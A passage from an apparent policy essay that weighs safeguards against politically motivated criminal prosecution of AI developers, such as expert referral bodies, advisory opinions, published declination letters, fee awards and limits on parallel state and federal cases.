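Congress could bar prosecutors from charging a technical AI offence unless an independent body of experts had first found a serious violation. Japanese competition law has a similar rule, under which prosecutors can bring the main criminal charges only after the Fair Trade Commission files an accusation. The expert body could stop a prosecutor who had mistaken an ordinary test failure for a dangerous one.

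France's experience is less encouraging. For decades its prosecutors could not bring ordinary tax-fraud cases unless the tax authorities filed a complaint first. Critics called this the "Bercy lock", after the finance ministry's address, and said it let officials protect wealthy taxpayers. In 2018 parliament required the authorities to refer the most serious cases to prosecutors automatically. An AI body should have a similar duty, and should give written reasons whenever it declines to refer a case.

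The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the obvious US candidate for the job, but it is not independent enough. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. A government that controlled both the centre and the prosecutors could use an expert finding to make a political case look respectable.

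Even honest experts need evidence, but state AI laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). A civil duty to preserve logs would make referrals more reliable and help an innocent company clear itself.

Requiring approval from senior career prosecutors would be easier to adopt, because the Justice Department already uses this kind of review. For decades, federal prosecutors needed permission from the Tax Division in Washington before bringing criminal tax charges. Specialists who see every case can notice when one office is charging conduct that others ignore. In AI cases, they could also learn enough about the technology to reject a bad theory before it reached a grand jury. Requiring approval would cause some delay, and cautious specialists might block good cases.

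This check fails when the pressure comes from above. In February 2025, political appointees ordered prosecutors to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York. The acting US attorney in Manhattan and several career prosecutors resigned rather than comply, but officials found a lawyer in Washington to sign the request. The judge dismissed the charges permanently so that the government could not revive them to pressure the mayor. The resignations alerted the public and the judge but did not save the case. An administration that wanted to charge an AI company could replace reluctant prosecutors in the same way.

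### Advance opinions and published reasons

Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned transaction and ask the Justice Department whether it would prosecute. The department must answer within 30 days of getting the information it needs. If it approves, the company's conduct is presumed lawful, although prosecutors can rebut that presumption.

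A similar procedure would help AI developers facing a broad safety offence. A company with a 1-in-1,000 estimate could learn the government's view before releasing its model rather than after being indicted. Published opinions, with secrets removed, would also gradually clarify what an open-ended standard requires.

The Justice Department has issued only a few dozen opinions under the bribery procedure in more than forty years, probably because a company that asks for one must reveal a doubtful plan to a prosecutor. An AI developer would have to reveal test results for an unreleased model and wait a month, which is a long time in this industry. The department would also need staff who could assess the results. A hostile government could keep asking for more information so that the 30-day period for answering never began. Treating silence as approval would prevent this but might let a dangerous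 model through. A federal opinion also would not protect the company from a case brought by Florida.

Published charging criteria give guidance even to companies that never ask prosecutors for it. Debbie Purdy, a British woman with multiple sclerosis, wanted to know whether her husband would face charges if he helped her travel to Switzerland to end her life. The offence of assisting suicide covered such help, but prosecutors rarely charged people in his position. In 2009 Britain's highest court ordered the Director of Public Prosecutions to publish the factors that would guide the decision. The offence remained broad, but people could now see roughly how prosecutors would apply it.

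The Justice Department publishes a lot of general guidance. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* quotes the law firm Mayer Brown calling a recent memorandum the department's most detailed explanation of how its new Fraud Division will handle companies. But criteria can reflect a government's politics. The factors that now deserve "great weight" in corporate fraud cases include immigration offences, according to Law360, and the next administration may choose different ones.

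Published reasons for declining cases could be more valuable than the criteria. Since 2016 the Justice Department has published some letters explaining why it did not prosecute companies that reported foreign bribery. If it did the same for every serious AI incident it declined to prosecute, a developer claiming selective prosecution could point to a rival that had done much the same thing and had not been prosecuted, which is the kind of comparison *Armstrong* requires. Publication would also make it easier to see a pattern of unexplained leniency towards the government's friends.

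The letter would harm companies that prosecutors investigated and cleared, because customers would learn about the investigation. Removing the names would do little to hide which company was involved, since only a handful train frontier models. As a compromise, prosecutors could give their full reasons to a judge or an inspector general and publish a summary later. Officials could still lie about their reasons, but a false written explanation is easier to expose than a reason they never gave.

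### Legal fees and parallel cases

The Hyde Amendment, which Congress passed in 1997, lets a court order the federal government to pay the legal fees of a defendant who wins. The defendant must show that the government's position was "vexatious, frivolous, or in bad faith". In theory this discourages weak cases and compensates people who fight them.

In practice it would do almost nothing for a frontier developer. Courts generally apply another fee law's limits, which exclude companies worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees. An engineer worth less than $2 million could qualify if she had paid for her own defence. A company that settles gets nothing because it has not won.

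The legal test is also hard to meet. Ali Shaygan, a Florida doctor, won an acquittal on 141 drug charges in 2009, and the trial judge awarded him about $600,000. An appeals court cancelled the award in 2011, holding that a prosecutor's ill will was not enough if the charges were objectively reasonable. Almost any charge under a vague AI offence would meet that standard. Congress could raise the wealth limits and make proof of an improper motive sufficient, but taxpayers would then pay rich companies, and prosecutors might avoid difficult cases that deserved a trial.

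Another safeguard is to limit parallel cases, which can put pressure on a developer by making it defend the same conduct more than once. The constitutional ban on trying someone twice does not stop a state and the federal government from each prosecuting the same conduct, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). A developer could settle with the federal government and then face charges in Florida. It might also have to defend a civil lawsuit while staying silent to protect itself in a criminal investigation.

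The Justice Department restrains itself to some extent. Under a policy dating from 1959, it usually does not prosecute after a state has done so unless an important federal interest remains unprotected. According to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026), its AI task force coordinates both criminal and civil enforcement. Dirty Static's *Government Renames AI, Launches Task Force* (2026) lists sorting out overlapping federal investigations among the task force's duties. Coordination can spare a company from answering the same questions repeatedly, but it can also combine the pressure from several cases in one office, and it doesn't bind the states.

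Many states have laws that limit second prosecutions. These laws stop an ambitious local prosecutor from reopening a case that another government has properly finished, but they can also help a president shield an ally. In 2019, New York created an exception so that it could prosecute certain people whom the president had pardoned, including his associates. An absolute ban on parallel AI cases would allow similar favouritism. Federal prosecutors could charge a favoured developer with a minor offence and accept a quick guilty plea, leaving the states unable to prosecute the remaining offences.
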